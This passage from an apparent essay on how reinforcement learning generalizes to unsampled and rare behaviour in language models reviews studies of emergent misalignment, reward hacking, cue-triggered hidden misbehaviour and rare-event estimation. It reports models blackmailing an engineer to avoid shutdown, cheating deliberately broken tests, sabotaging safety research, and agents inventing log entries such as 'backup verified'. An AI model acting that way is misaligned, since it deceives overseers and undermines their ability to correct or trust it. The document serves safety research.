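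The effects of a group of rollouts add up. In the first section's example, clearing temporary files (A) had an advantage of +0.3 and deleting the colleague's folder (D) had −0.4. Suppose that deleting the backup (E) has a similarity of 4 to D, because both destroy something without permission, and a similarity of 6 to A, because both use deletion commands. If the other two responses have no effect, the total is $0.3 \times 6 - 0.4 \times 4 = +0.2$, and E becomes slightly more likely. If E's similarity to A were 3 instead, the total would be −0.7 and E would become less likely, even though the four scores would be the same.

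Training on some prompts changes behaviour in new situations only because the policy uses the same weights for every prompt. If each prompt had its own table of logits, the similarity between any two prompts would be zero. The formula describes one small step of plain gradient ascent, and the similarities change as the weights do, so the formula alone can't predict a whole training run.

### Learning some mathematics problems at the expense of others

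Nguyen and colleagues looked for these side effects by training three open models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math, on about 40,000 mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. They tested the models on two years of AIME problems, MATH500 and Minerva. Average accuracy on a single attempt rose steadily, but pass@256, the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts, fell below the base model's level after about 300 steps and kept falling.

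GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy in all 12 combinations of the three models and four benchmarks, but lowered the success rate over many attempts in 10 of them. On Minerva, the 7-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 11.6 to 29.4 percent, while its success rate over 256 attempts fell from 66.9 to 60.7 percent.

Calculating $K$ directly takes too much compute for a language model, so the researchers measured its effects. They had the base model write four responses to each training prompt and tracked how each update changed the probability of these responses. The changes grew larger as training went on, and the correct responses became less likely. Any policy that moves away from the base model must, on average, give lower log-probabilities to the base model's samples, but it need not do so for the correct ones. Across pairs of saved versions of a model, a larger fall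 in the probability of correct responses went with a larger fall in pass@128.

The Minerva results show how training with a correct reward can reinforce a preference that does harm on other problems. The Qwen models initially solved problems either by writing code or by reasoning in words. Reasoning in words was initially more accurate on the training problems, and training made it more common. This preference carried over to Minerva, where writing code was initially more accurate, and by the end of training the policy had largely stopped writing code. The checker would have marked the code solutions to Minerva problems as correct, but it never scored them because those problems were not in training.

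This harm was avoidable. When Nguyen and colleagues trained only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong, and penalised forgetting the base model's responses, the success rate over many attempts ended above the base model's in 9 of the 12 combinations.

### An honest chatbot and a maintenance log

In mathematics, the test problems resemble the training problems. The harder case for safety is when training in one kind of situation has to change behaviour in another. Suppose a developer trains the server assistant to be honest in ordinary conversation. The reward model gives high scores when the assistant admits that it doesn't know something and low scores when it invents an answer. After training, the assistant is reliably honest with users.

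Later the assistant runs the nightly maintenance on its own. The backup fails, and the job cannot close until someone enters "backup verified" in the log. The assistant could report the failure or write the false entry. An accurate reward model would give the false entry a low score, but no training rollout contained such a log. By the formula, training discourages the false entry only if the updates from the conversations moved the weights in a direction that also makes it less likely.

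Training an assistant to be honest with users would also make it less likely to write a false entry, such as "backup verified", in a maintenance job if it produces that entry through much the same internal computation as a lie to a user. This is more likely if some training conversations made honesty difficult, for example by requiring the assistant to admit its own mistake, and if the training covered several formats, including tool calls. It would not happen if the assistant had learned something narrower that earned the same scores, such as using phrases like "I'm not sure" or avoiding claims that the user could check. If the developer separately rewarded the assistant for closing maintenance jobs, some of those updates may have made the false entry more likely.

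Rewarding true statements does not necessarily make a model honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an answer as truthful if it matches the facts and honest if it matches what the agent believes. A reward model can check whether an answer is truthful, but the paper warns that training on this check may still produce an agent that is dishonest outside the training distribution.

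An agent can also know the relevant rule and decide that it doesn't apply. *Trilemma* (2026) placed agents in conflicts between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, and tracked when they invented events, statements or record entries. Of 20 agents that acknowledged a claim was false and made it anyway, 18 first argued away their doubt, and 12 of those ended up treating the claim as true. Explicitly asking the agents to be honest did not resolve the conflict. The experiment tested instructions, not training, but it shows one way that honesty training could fail to carry over to log entries. An assistant that has learned never to lie may conclude that writing "backup verified" without checking isn't a lie, because the backup usually works.

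### Safety training that stopped at the chat window

Anthropic had this problem with its Claude 4 models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that nearly all of the company's reinforcement learning environments for harmlessness at the time were conversations without tool calls. In fictional tests where the models acted as agents, they sometimes did things such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers considered whether some part of training had rewarded this and concluded that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible. Where that training gave no guidance, the models fell back on patterns from pretraining, including stories about misbehaving AI.

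They then tried several kinds of additional training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests.

| Additional training | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of refusing similar temptations | 15% |
| Refusals of similar temptations that also explain the values behind them | 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |
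| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

The second row is surprising because the examples closely resembled the tests and the model refused the temptation in every one, yet the lesson barely carried over. The advice conversations resembled the tests much less, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, but they worked far better with a small amount of text. A lesson therefore does not necessarily transfer best between the situations that look most alike to a person.

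More varied training environments also helped. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and more complex instructions to their conversational training environments, reinforcement learning reduced misbehaviour in the agent tests faster, even though the model never needed the tools. The experiments in the table used supervised fine-tuning, but the researchers report similar effects from reinforcement learning with the same prompts. They tested their own company's models on a limited set of scenarios, and they say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other scenarios.

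*Spilling the Beans* (2025) also reports that models fine-tuned to admit simple mistakes became more honest in settings far from the training, such as questions about a hidden objective. These objectives came from the models' instructions, and the models had little incentive to keep them secret, so the study is weaker evidence about models that acquired an objective through training and have reasons to hide it.

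### Narrow training that spread to broad misbehaviour

Harmful training on a narrow task can also change behaviour outside that task, as Betley and colleagues showed in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, in which the assistant always supplied insecure code without saying so. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

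Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and then with reinforcement learning. They trained OpenAI's o3-mini with graders that rewarded incorrect answers in four subject areas, and significant misbehaviour appeared in many cases. The graders gave the model only one number per response, whereas fine-tuning gives it complete responses to imitate. Because that was enough to produce broad misbehaviour, the researchers suggest that training may have strengthened a pattern already present in the model.

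They looked for that pattern inside GPT-4o by comparing its internal activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. One feature, which they call a toxic persona, was active in every broadly misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, blocked a similar set of internal directions throughout fine-tuning, which reduced the share of misaligned responses from 27.7 percent to zero. Blocking a random set of the same size had no effect. However, blocking the original set also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour. The first fine-tuning step alone predicted how a measure of broad misalignment would change over the next 375 steps, which suggests that the single-step formula describes an effect that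 persists beyond that step. All of Nadaf's measurements came from one model with 14 billion parameters.

Broad effects are also uneven. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misbehaviour after narrow training varied from question to question, and that a model's internal activity on a question before training helped predict how badly it would answer afterwards. The formula gives reason to expect this, because the effect on each response depends on how the existing weights relate it to the training examples.

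### Reward hacking and the lessons it teaches

In these studies the developers wrote bad examples or rewarded bad answers on purpose. Developers could more easily produce the same effect by accident through reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that models trained in exploitable programming environments went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims.

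Jose and Stastny independently replicated the spread. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, and gave the model instructions that described ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. They did five runs for each version of the setup. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated almost every time by the end. As cheating increased, misbehaviour also rose in unrelated tests, which included opportunities to blackmail someone and to frame a colleague for a violation. Misbehaviour did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Once cheating was universal, the advantages fell to nearly zero and the model stopped changing.

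In some runs, Jose and Stastny told the model in its instructions that cheating was acceptable in this case, a technique researchers call inoculation prompting. These models also learned to cheat, but they scored about as well on the unrelated tests as models that had never cheated. This result bears directly on premise 3, because the rewards followed the same rule and reinforced the same tricks, yet the effect on unsampled behaviour was different. In the formula, the added statement changed the prompt, and with it the similarity between cheating and other kinds of misbehaviour. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, so the effect may depend on the model or the environment.

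Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the same point before reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model endorsed this view when asked, even when challenged. After learning to cheat, however, it was more misaligned than the models that had not been trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 in the five ordinary runs. A developer who had only questioned the model before reinforcement learning would have expected it to be less misaligned.

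*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's earlier training also affects what it learns from well-intentioned training. Two models received identical alignment fine-tuning but came to hold different values, because the documents they had trained on earlier described their intended principles differently. The same training examples can therefore lead to different behaviour in new situations.

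The reward hacking experiments rewarded cheating, which an accurate reward model would have scored low. They are evidence about how far the effects of an update can spread to unsampled behaviour, but they don't show whether the effects of training with accurate rewards would spread as far.

### Training that improved untrained cases

The largest test of that question is OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote realistic conversations that call for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about irreversible harm, in twelve fields including health, law and engineering. They replaced 5 percent of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of ordinary training.

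The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, by an average of 9.1 percentage points. Other people had built most of these evaluations for other purposes. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on three evaluations. Deceptive use of tools decreased even though the added conversations had not specifically trained good behaviour with tools, which is the kind of carry-over that the maintenance log would need.

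In a stricter test, the added 5 percent covered only health. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, including these:

| Evaluation (higher is better) | Ordinary training | With health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 |
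| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference could be due to chance, but the other three were statistically significant. Training a model on scores for medical conversations changed how it behaved on programming tasks. These results are a serious objection to a strong form of premise 3, the claim that training teaches the policy nothing about situations it has not sampled.

These results do not show that the carry-over is dependable. A score of 0.400 on the impossible coding tasks still means a lot of cheating, and an average over many prompts gives little information about behaviour that occurs once in a million episodes. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 and found an average correlation of only about 0.11 between scores on different alignment evaluations. This was more than chance would produce, but far too little for a good result on one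 evaluation to guarantee a good result on another. If good conduct were a single trait that training could raise everywhere at once, the correlation should be much higher.

### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

A problem can also remain after good training appears to have solved it. Researchers found in 2024 that a behaviour triggered by a particular condition could survive safety training in which that condition never occurred. More recent work shows that such triggers can arise without anyone planting them.

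Wang and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples fully reversed the misbehaviour caused by training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues tried the same approach with up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Their models could behave well on the standard questions but still misbehave when the prompt resembled the original programming data, for instance by asking for the answer as a Python string.

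Mixing good and bad examples from the start had a similar result. GPT-4o trained on 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of the standard questions, but the rate was 22.3 percent when the instructions asked for answers as a Python string. In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes, a fifth of them for poisoned fish dishes. The model answered "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" harmlessly, but when the question mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned.

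The harmless examples had changed the policy's behaviour in the contexts where they were sampled and in many similar ones, so its answers to the standard questions showed no misbehaviour. They changed it much less where the prompt contained a cue from the harmful data. Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. When Dubiński and colleagues trained on responses that the model itself had written, which is closer to reinforcement learning, the hidden misbehaviour was rarer but did not disappear. They also note that in Anthropic's 2025 reward hacking study, a model that later went through RLHF showed misbehaviour that depended on context.

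### Whether policies learn to reason about reward

According to the influence formula, each update strengthens whatever produced the sampled response. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner used this idea to argue more broadly that reward strengthens only the computations behind actions the agent takes, and so does not in general create agents that want reward.

In Turner's example, an agent gets a reward whenever it puts trash in a bin. While it does so, its decisions depend on where the trash and the bin are, and the updates strengthen those ways of deciding. A button that delivered reward directly might give the agent far more, but if the agent never pressed it in training, no update has favoured pressing it. As with the deleted backup, the button's high score has no effect because the policy never sampled the behaviour that would earn it.

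Critics replied that training may still favour policies that reason about reward. A policy that does whatever it expects to score highest will tend to outscore one that simply tries to do the task, because real scores never match the task exactly. This difference appears in ordinary rollouts, without unusual exploration, so gradient ascent should move towards the policy that scores better. Turner answered that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that accompanies it. If the goal in a maze is always the only red object, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward.

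In 2023 Turner narrowed his claim to model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust the policy from rewards it has received without planning through a model of the environment. An agent that plans by predicting the reward of each option can choose an option for a reward it has never received. In 2025 he also acknowledged that a pretrained language model can already think about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so RLHF may well strengthen such thoughts.

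The critics' main point is weaker when the reward model is accurate, because a rollout then scores high exactly when it does the task well. Training therefore favours neither a policy that pursues the score nor one that pursues the task, unless one of them is better at working out what an unclear prompt requires. Both could learn to behave well, but for different reasons.

A policy that reasons about reward could even get around premise 1. The server assistant might avoid deleting the backup because it predicts a low score, although the reward model never scored a deletion. The reward model would then influence unsampled behaviour through the policy's prediction of its scores. That prediction might be wrong in an unfamiliar situation, and it affects behaviour only if the assistant expects to be scored. An assistant that reports the failed backup in the maintenance log because a grader would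 penalize a false entry loses that reason when it believes nobody will grade the log, whereas an assistant that has learned to keep accurate records still has a reason to report the failure. The two earn the same scores unless some training rollouts include situations in which the policy believes no one is scoring it.

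## Rare actions with very bad consequences

Even if training generalizes well, the policy will still make some mistakes in situations it did not sample. How much they matter depends on how much harm one mistake does. A confusing report from the server assistant wastes a minute of a colleague's time, and the developer can use the report to improve the assistant. But if the assistant deletes the only backup, the data are gone before the developer can correct the behaviour through training.

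### Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano drew this distinction in 2021. In a low-stakes setting, any small number of decisions matters very little, so only the system's average behaviour counts, measured over a period much longer than the developer needs to collect new data and retrain the system.

In his formal version, $\rho$ is the largest difference that one decision can make to the outcome if all later decisions are good, $k$ is the number of decisions the system makes before training can use the data from a given decision, and $T$ is the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a well-behaved model, within a constant multiple of $\rho k \sqrt{T}$. The allowed shortfall per decision is then proportional to $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$, which shrinks as the system makes more decisions.

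Suppose the server assistant makes 100 million decisions and the delay is 100 decisions. If the constant is 1, the allowed shortfall is $0.01\rho$ per decision, or a million times $\rho$ in total. If a bad decision wastes at most a minute of someone's time, the allowed shortfall is 0.6 seconds per decision. But if a bad decision can destroy the customer database, the total allowed shortfall is worth a million customer databases, so the bound guarantees nothing.

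In a low-stakes setting, continued training with an accurate reward model is enough, because the assistant's ordinary work supplies the rollouts. A mistake that does little harm each time must happen often to do much harm in total, and the reward model can score it each time. The assistant may do badly for a while in a new kind of situation, but further training corrects this. Premise 2 has little force here because the policy samples the bad behaviour that matters. Christiano's argument is informal for neural networks, because it relies on a guarantee for gradient descent that holds when the loss function is convex, or bowl-shaped, and theirs are not. The argument also compares the system with the best model that training could find.

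In a high-stakes setting, a single instance of some action does unacceptable harm, so a developer who waits for the action to occur in ordinary work is too late to prevent that harm. Christiano described this case in 2016 as learning with catastrophes. In his model, an agent acts in a series of episodes and fails outright if any real episode ends in a catastrophe. The developer can use a judge to check whether any transcript, including an invented one, is catastrophic, but the agent cannot consult the judge while it acts. A transcript counts as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in a situation it should have been able to handle. Christiano also assumes that some policy never causes a catastrophe, whatever the environment does.

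The judge is much like an accurate reward model. If the developer could consult it without limit, they could solve the problem by running the agent in every possible environment before each real episode, adding any catastrophic transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeating until no such transcript remained. For a competent learner, this process provably ends, without a large penalty or a better judge. The difficulty is the search, because there are exponentially many environments to try.

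### Setting the penalty in proportion to the harm

A developer might hope to offset rarity with a larger penalty. An accurate reward model would presumably score losing a backup far below writing a confusing report, in proportion to the harm. The policy gradient weights each score by the response's probability, so a rare response with a huge penalty can affect the average update as much as a common one with a small penalty.

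The two-action example from earlier confirms this. Let the harmful action have probability $p$ and score $-C$, and let the other action score 0. By the same steps as before, the gap between the logits changes at the rate $-2Cp(1-p)$, which gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -2C\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

When $p$ is small, the last factor is close to 1, and the solution from a starting probability $p_0$ is

$$p(t) \approx \frac{p_0}{1 + 2C p_0 t}.$$

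The probability halves after about $1/(2Cp_0)$ time units, where one unit is again a learning rate of 1 applied for one step.

| Starting probability | Time to halve, C = 1 | C = 1,000 | C = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| 0.000001 | 500,000 | 500 | 0.5 |
| 0.00000001 | 50 million | 50,000 | 50 |

A one-in-a-million action takes 500,000 units of time to become half as likely with a penalty of 1, but only half a unit with a penalty of a million. After a long time, $p$ is close to $1/(2Ct)$ whatever its starting value, so the expected harm per rollout, $Cp$, falls to about $1/(2t)$ for both mild and terrible actions. Rare disasters therefore affect the objective, and exact gradient ascent with proportionate penalties would suppress them. Real training differs from this calculation in how it treats large scores and how many rollouts it draws.

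### Large penalties in sampled training

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, worked through this problem for self-driving cars. In their setup, an ordinary trip earns between −1 and 1 and an accident earns $-r$. Accidents that happen with probability $p$ lower the average reward by about $pr$, which is only 0.001 per trip when $r = 1{,}000$ and $p$ is one in a million. A more reckless driving style that gained 0.01 per trip from extra overtaking would then score higher, even if it made accidents ten times as common. The penalty therefore has to be much larger than $1/p$ to hold the probability of an accident to $p$.

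A penalty that large makes the reward extremely noisy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that the variance of the reward grows as $pr^2$. If $p$ is one in a million and $r$ is 10 million, the variance is about 100 million and the standard deviation is 10,000, although the rewards for ordinary trips differ by at most 2. A developer would need about 100 million trips to estimate the average reward to within 1. Subtracting a baseline doesn't help much, because the baseline is as hard to estimate as the reward. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) argues that the policy gradient has a similar problem, because most of the useful information comes from rare critical events and the variance of the estimate can mislead learning.

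Language-model training often limits the size of the penalty. In the first section's example, the backup deletion (E) scored −10, which was 7.95 below its group's mean. GRPO divides that difference by the group's standard deviation, about 4.6, to get an advantage of −1.73. If E had scored −10 million, the standard deviation would have grown with it, and the advantage would still have been −1.73. Deleting the colleague's folder received −1.57 in its own group, so the two actions get almost the same penalty. In a group of $G$ responses, one extremely low score gets an advantage of about $-\sqrt{G-1}$ however low it is, which is −3.9 for a group of 16.

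PPO limits the effect of a large penalty differently. With a clipping range of 20 percent, the incentive to make a penalized action less likely disappears once its probability has fallen by a fifth, whether the penalty was 10 or 10 million. Gradient clipping, if used, also caps the effect of a single rollout. These limits keep training stable. Variants of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards restore the effect of a large penalty, along with the variance it causes.

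A reward model fitted to comparisons may not penalise a very bad action in proportion to its harm. Comparisons show which response is better but not by how much, so if everyone prefers a clear report to a muddled one, and everyone prefers keeping the backup to deleting it, the two sets of comparisons look the same.

Even an unlimited penalty has no direct effect if the policy never samples the action. Suppose the harmful action has a probability of one in 100 million, its penalty is 100 million and training draws 9.2 million rollouts, as in one pass through DeepSeek's mathematics questions. Averaged over many such runs, the penalty is correct, at 1 per rollout, but the developer has only one run. About 91 percent of runs would contain no harmful rollout, as calculated in the first section. Nearly all the others would contain exactly one, with a score of −100 million.

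Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that learning alone cannot guarantee safety, and split the driving policy in two. A learned part chooses goals, such as a speed, a lane position and which cars to give way to. A planner that does not learn then turns these goals into a path, subject to fixed rules such as keeping away from the predicted paths of other cars. The server assistant's equivalent would be a permission check that refuses any command that removes the last backup. Such a check works even if the policy rarely attempts the deletion, but the developer has to anticipate the harm and write a rule that recognizes it.

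### Training volume and deployment volume

A failure too rare to appear in training can still happen often in use, because a popular model produces far more responses in use than in training. Deployed language models receive billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). The table compares one billion responses a day with the 9.2 million rollouts in DeepSeek's mathematics example, assuming that the failure is equally likely in both.

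| Probability of the failure | Chance of at least one in 9.2 million rollouts | Average number in a billion responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 99.99% | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in 10 million | 60% | 100 a day |
| 1 in 100 million | 9% | 10 a day |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.9% | 1 a day |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.09% | 1 every 10 days |

At a billion responses a day, a deployed model generates as many responses in about 13 minutes as it did in the entire example training run. A failure that occurs once in 100 million responses would probably never appear in training, but would then happen about ten times a day in deployment.

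The comparison is rough. Most responses to the public are chat answers that could not delete a backup. Only episodes in which the harmful action is possible matter here, and there may be far fewer than a billion of them. But the training rollouts may include no such episodes, and DeepSeek's answers to mathematics questions included none.

### Forgetting a mistake after learning to avoid it

If a disaster does appear in training and the policy learns to avoid it, later rollouts will no longer include it, so the reward model will have no examples of it to penalize.

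Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied how deep Q-networks can return to disastrous actions they had learned to avoid. These neural networks predict the total future reward of each possible action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest prediction. They train on a store of past experience called a replay buffer. In a simple game called Adventure Seeker, a player on a hill earns more for standing higher up but falls off if it goes too far. The network quickly learned to stay away from the edge. With more training, its policy collapsed into always moving uphill, and the player fell again.

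Lipton and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. Once the falls drop out of the buffer, the network trains almost entirely on safe experience, and nothing keeps its predictions for the edge low. A buffer that kept every experience would have a similar problem, because the falls would become a tiny fraction of it. An agent with a separate table entry for each state would not forget, because updates to one state leave the others unchanged. The network also kept failing at a constant rate in Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart.

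Showing the network its past failures more often did not help. Lipton and colleagues then trained a second network, the fear model, to predict whether a failure would follow within a set number of steps, and subtracted its prediction from the reward. Half of this network's training examples always came from the moments before past failures. With the fear model, every agent in Adventure Seeker stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, some runs failed when the fear model predicted failures only five steps ahead, because by then the agent could no longer keep the pole from falling.

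These were small networks playing simple games, and they learned by a different method from PPO and GRPO. But PPO and GRPO discard old rollouts even sooner, so they offer no more protection against this kind of forgetting. The two-action example suggests what the result might look like. Suppose that the side effects of other training raise the log-odds of the harmful action at a constant rate $d$, while the penalty lowers them at the rate $2Cp$. The two balance when

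$$p = \frac{d}{2C}.$$

With $d = 0.001$ and a penalty of 1, the policy settles at one harmful action in 2,000 rollouts, even with exact gradients. Below that rate, the penalty is too weak to stop the action's probability from rising again. A penalty of 1,000 lowers the rate to one in 2 million, but a developer who draws only a few thousand rollouts would rarely sample the action.

Whether $d$ is positive depends on what else the policy is learning. If the assistant avoids deleting the backup because of a general caution that other tasks keep rewarding, training continues to reinforce the lesson even when the policy samples no deletions. If it learned a narrow rule, later training on freeing disk space quickly might gradually erase that rule. Nguyen and colleagues' mathematics experiments show a similar effect on good behaviour in language models. As training on other problems continued, correct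 answers that the base model used to give became less likely.

### Practising on dangerous situations

Developers can instead expose the policy to dangerous situations more often in training than in use. *Online Learning 2*, which develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, shows when this works in a simplified problem. A learner first explores several fixed policies in a setting where catastrophes do no damage, such as a simulation. It then commits to one policy, which must almost never cause a catastrophe in use. The payoff includes a penalty for risk that grows as the developer's risk tolerance shrinks, and the tolerance can be very small.

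Suppose one in a million of the server assistant's tasks involves a server with a single backup, and a candidate policy always deletes that backup. If the learner samples tasks as often as they occur in ordinary use, it needs about 3 million tasks for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one deletion. If half of the practice tasks involve a single backup, it has a 97 percent chance after five tasks.

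The learner does not know where each policy is dangerous, so it samples situations from a guess and then corrects for oversampling the dangerous ones. The guess must contain a "grain of truth", meaning it gives dangerous situations at least a known fraction of the weight they should have. The number of samples needed then depends on how good the guess is and no longer on the tiny risk tolerance. The learner can also cap the penalty and still pick a nearly optimal policy for the original problem. The developer therefore doesn't need a penalty of a million if the dangerous situation comes up in half the practice tasks.

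The conditions are hard to meet. The guess has to cover the dangerous situations of every candidate policy, and the learner has to know how often each situation occurs in ordinary use. At least one policy must be free of risk. Exploration must also be harmless, which it isn't if an AI system can escape the simulation.

The result also assumes that the danger comes from rare situations. If the assistant works on single-backup servers every day but deletes the backup on only one in a million, adding more single-backup tasks produces hardly any deletions. The developer would also have to change what the policy does in those tasks, and the next section describes ways to do that.

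The bandit learner in *Online Learning 2* chooses among fixed policies, so it cannot forget anything. A neural network can forget, so it may need repeated exposure to dangerous situations throughout training, in a form that teaches it to recognize danger early. This difference may explain why the bandit result seems to conflict with Lipton and colleagues' finding that showing past failures more often did not help.

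### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Before release, a developer can at least estimate how often a model will fail, but ordinary testing has the same problem as training, because a failure has to occur before anyone can count it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers had an unreleased model write the next response in past ChatGPT conversations and counted the misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers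 attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

A simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing it is about 10 percent. Simulation therefore works well for moderately rare behaviour but not for the rarest disasters.

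Jones and colleagues try to forecast failures that do not appear in the test. A model assigns a probability to every response, so a developer can calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is without waiting for the model to write it. They measure this probability for each test query and look at how the highest values grow with the number of queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. In their data, $-\log Q(n)$ shrinks as a power of $n$, so each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies it by the same factor.

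Suppose one query in 100 has a failure probability above one in a million, and one query in 1,000 has a failure probability above one in 10,000. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −13.8 and −9.2, so a tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm by two-thirds. Extrapolating at that rate gives the following values.

| Share of queries | Failure probability of at least |
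|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% |

A test with 1,000 queries could suggest that some of the 100,000 queries in a deployment will fail more than 1 percent of the time, even if every test query failed far less often.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst case among 90,000, and 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their misuse tests, the method underestimated the worst case 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

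The forecasts fit a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test, so they depend heavily on which queries the test included. They also assume that later queries come from the same source. A failure that needs a particular cue, like the fishing trip in the previous section, could depart from the line because the test might not include the cue. The largest deployments in the study were only about a thousand times the size of the tests, and the gap between testing and use is much larger for a popular product.

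### Sampling from a model altered to fail

Calculating the probability of a single response isn't enough when a failure can take many forms. The server assistant could delete the backup with many different commands, and the developer needs their combined probability. Angell and colleagues first sampled many responses to each request. They gave five small safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the safety training, and used another model to judge whether the answers were harmful.

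| Model | Requests answered harmfully in one attempt using the likeliest tokens | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 random attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Safety training had made harmful answers to many requests rare without eliminating them. The judge's errors could explain part of the increase. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to about 63 percent of the requests. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge's false alarm rate was lower than that, at least for Olmo's answers.

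Drawing 10,000 responses to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and then corrected for the change. Suppose an altered server assistant deletes the backup in half of its rollouts, and each of those rollouts is 500,000 times as likely as under the original model. Then 100 rollouts contain about 50 deletions, and each counts as only 1/500,000 of a deletion. The estimate is $50/500{,}000/100$, or one in a million. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than if they had simply counted harmful answers from the original model.

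They needed examples of harmful answers to build the altered model, and such examples are hard to get when the failure is very rare. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoid this requirement by training a copy of the model towards the failure. They use a score that improves gradually as the copy gets closer to the failure, and penalise the copy for drifting too far from the original. They tested this on more than 300 events, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. On one group of events with probabilities below one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the training of the copy. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, 95 percent of the estimates for events that rare were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

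An error of a factor of 16 is small enough to tell a one-in-a-billion failure from a one-in-a-million failure. But the models had only 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the researchers chose events whose true probabilities they could check. A real failure, such as an agent deleting data after a long series of commands, is harder to define and to train towards. The copy may also miss some ways of failing, which usually makes the estimate too low and occasionally far too high. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, say that this kind of analysis is still at an early stage for language models.

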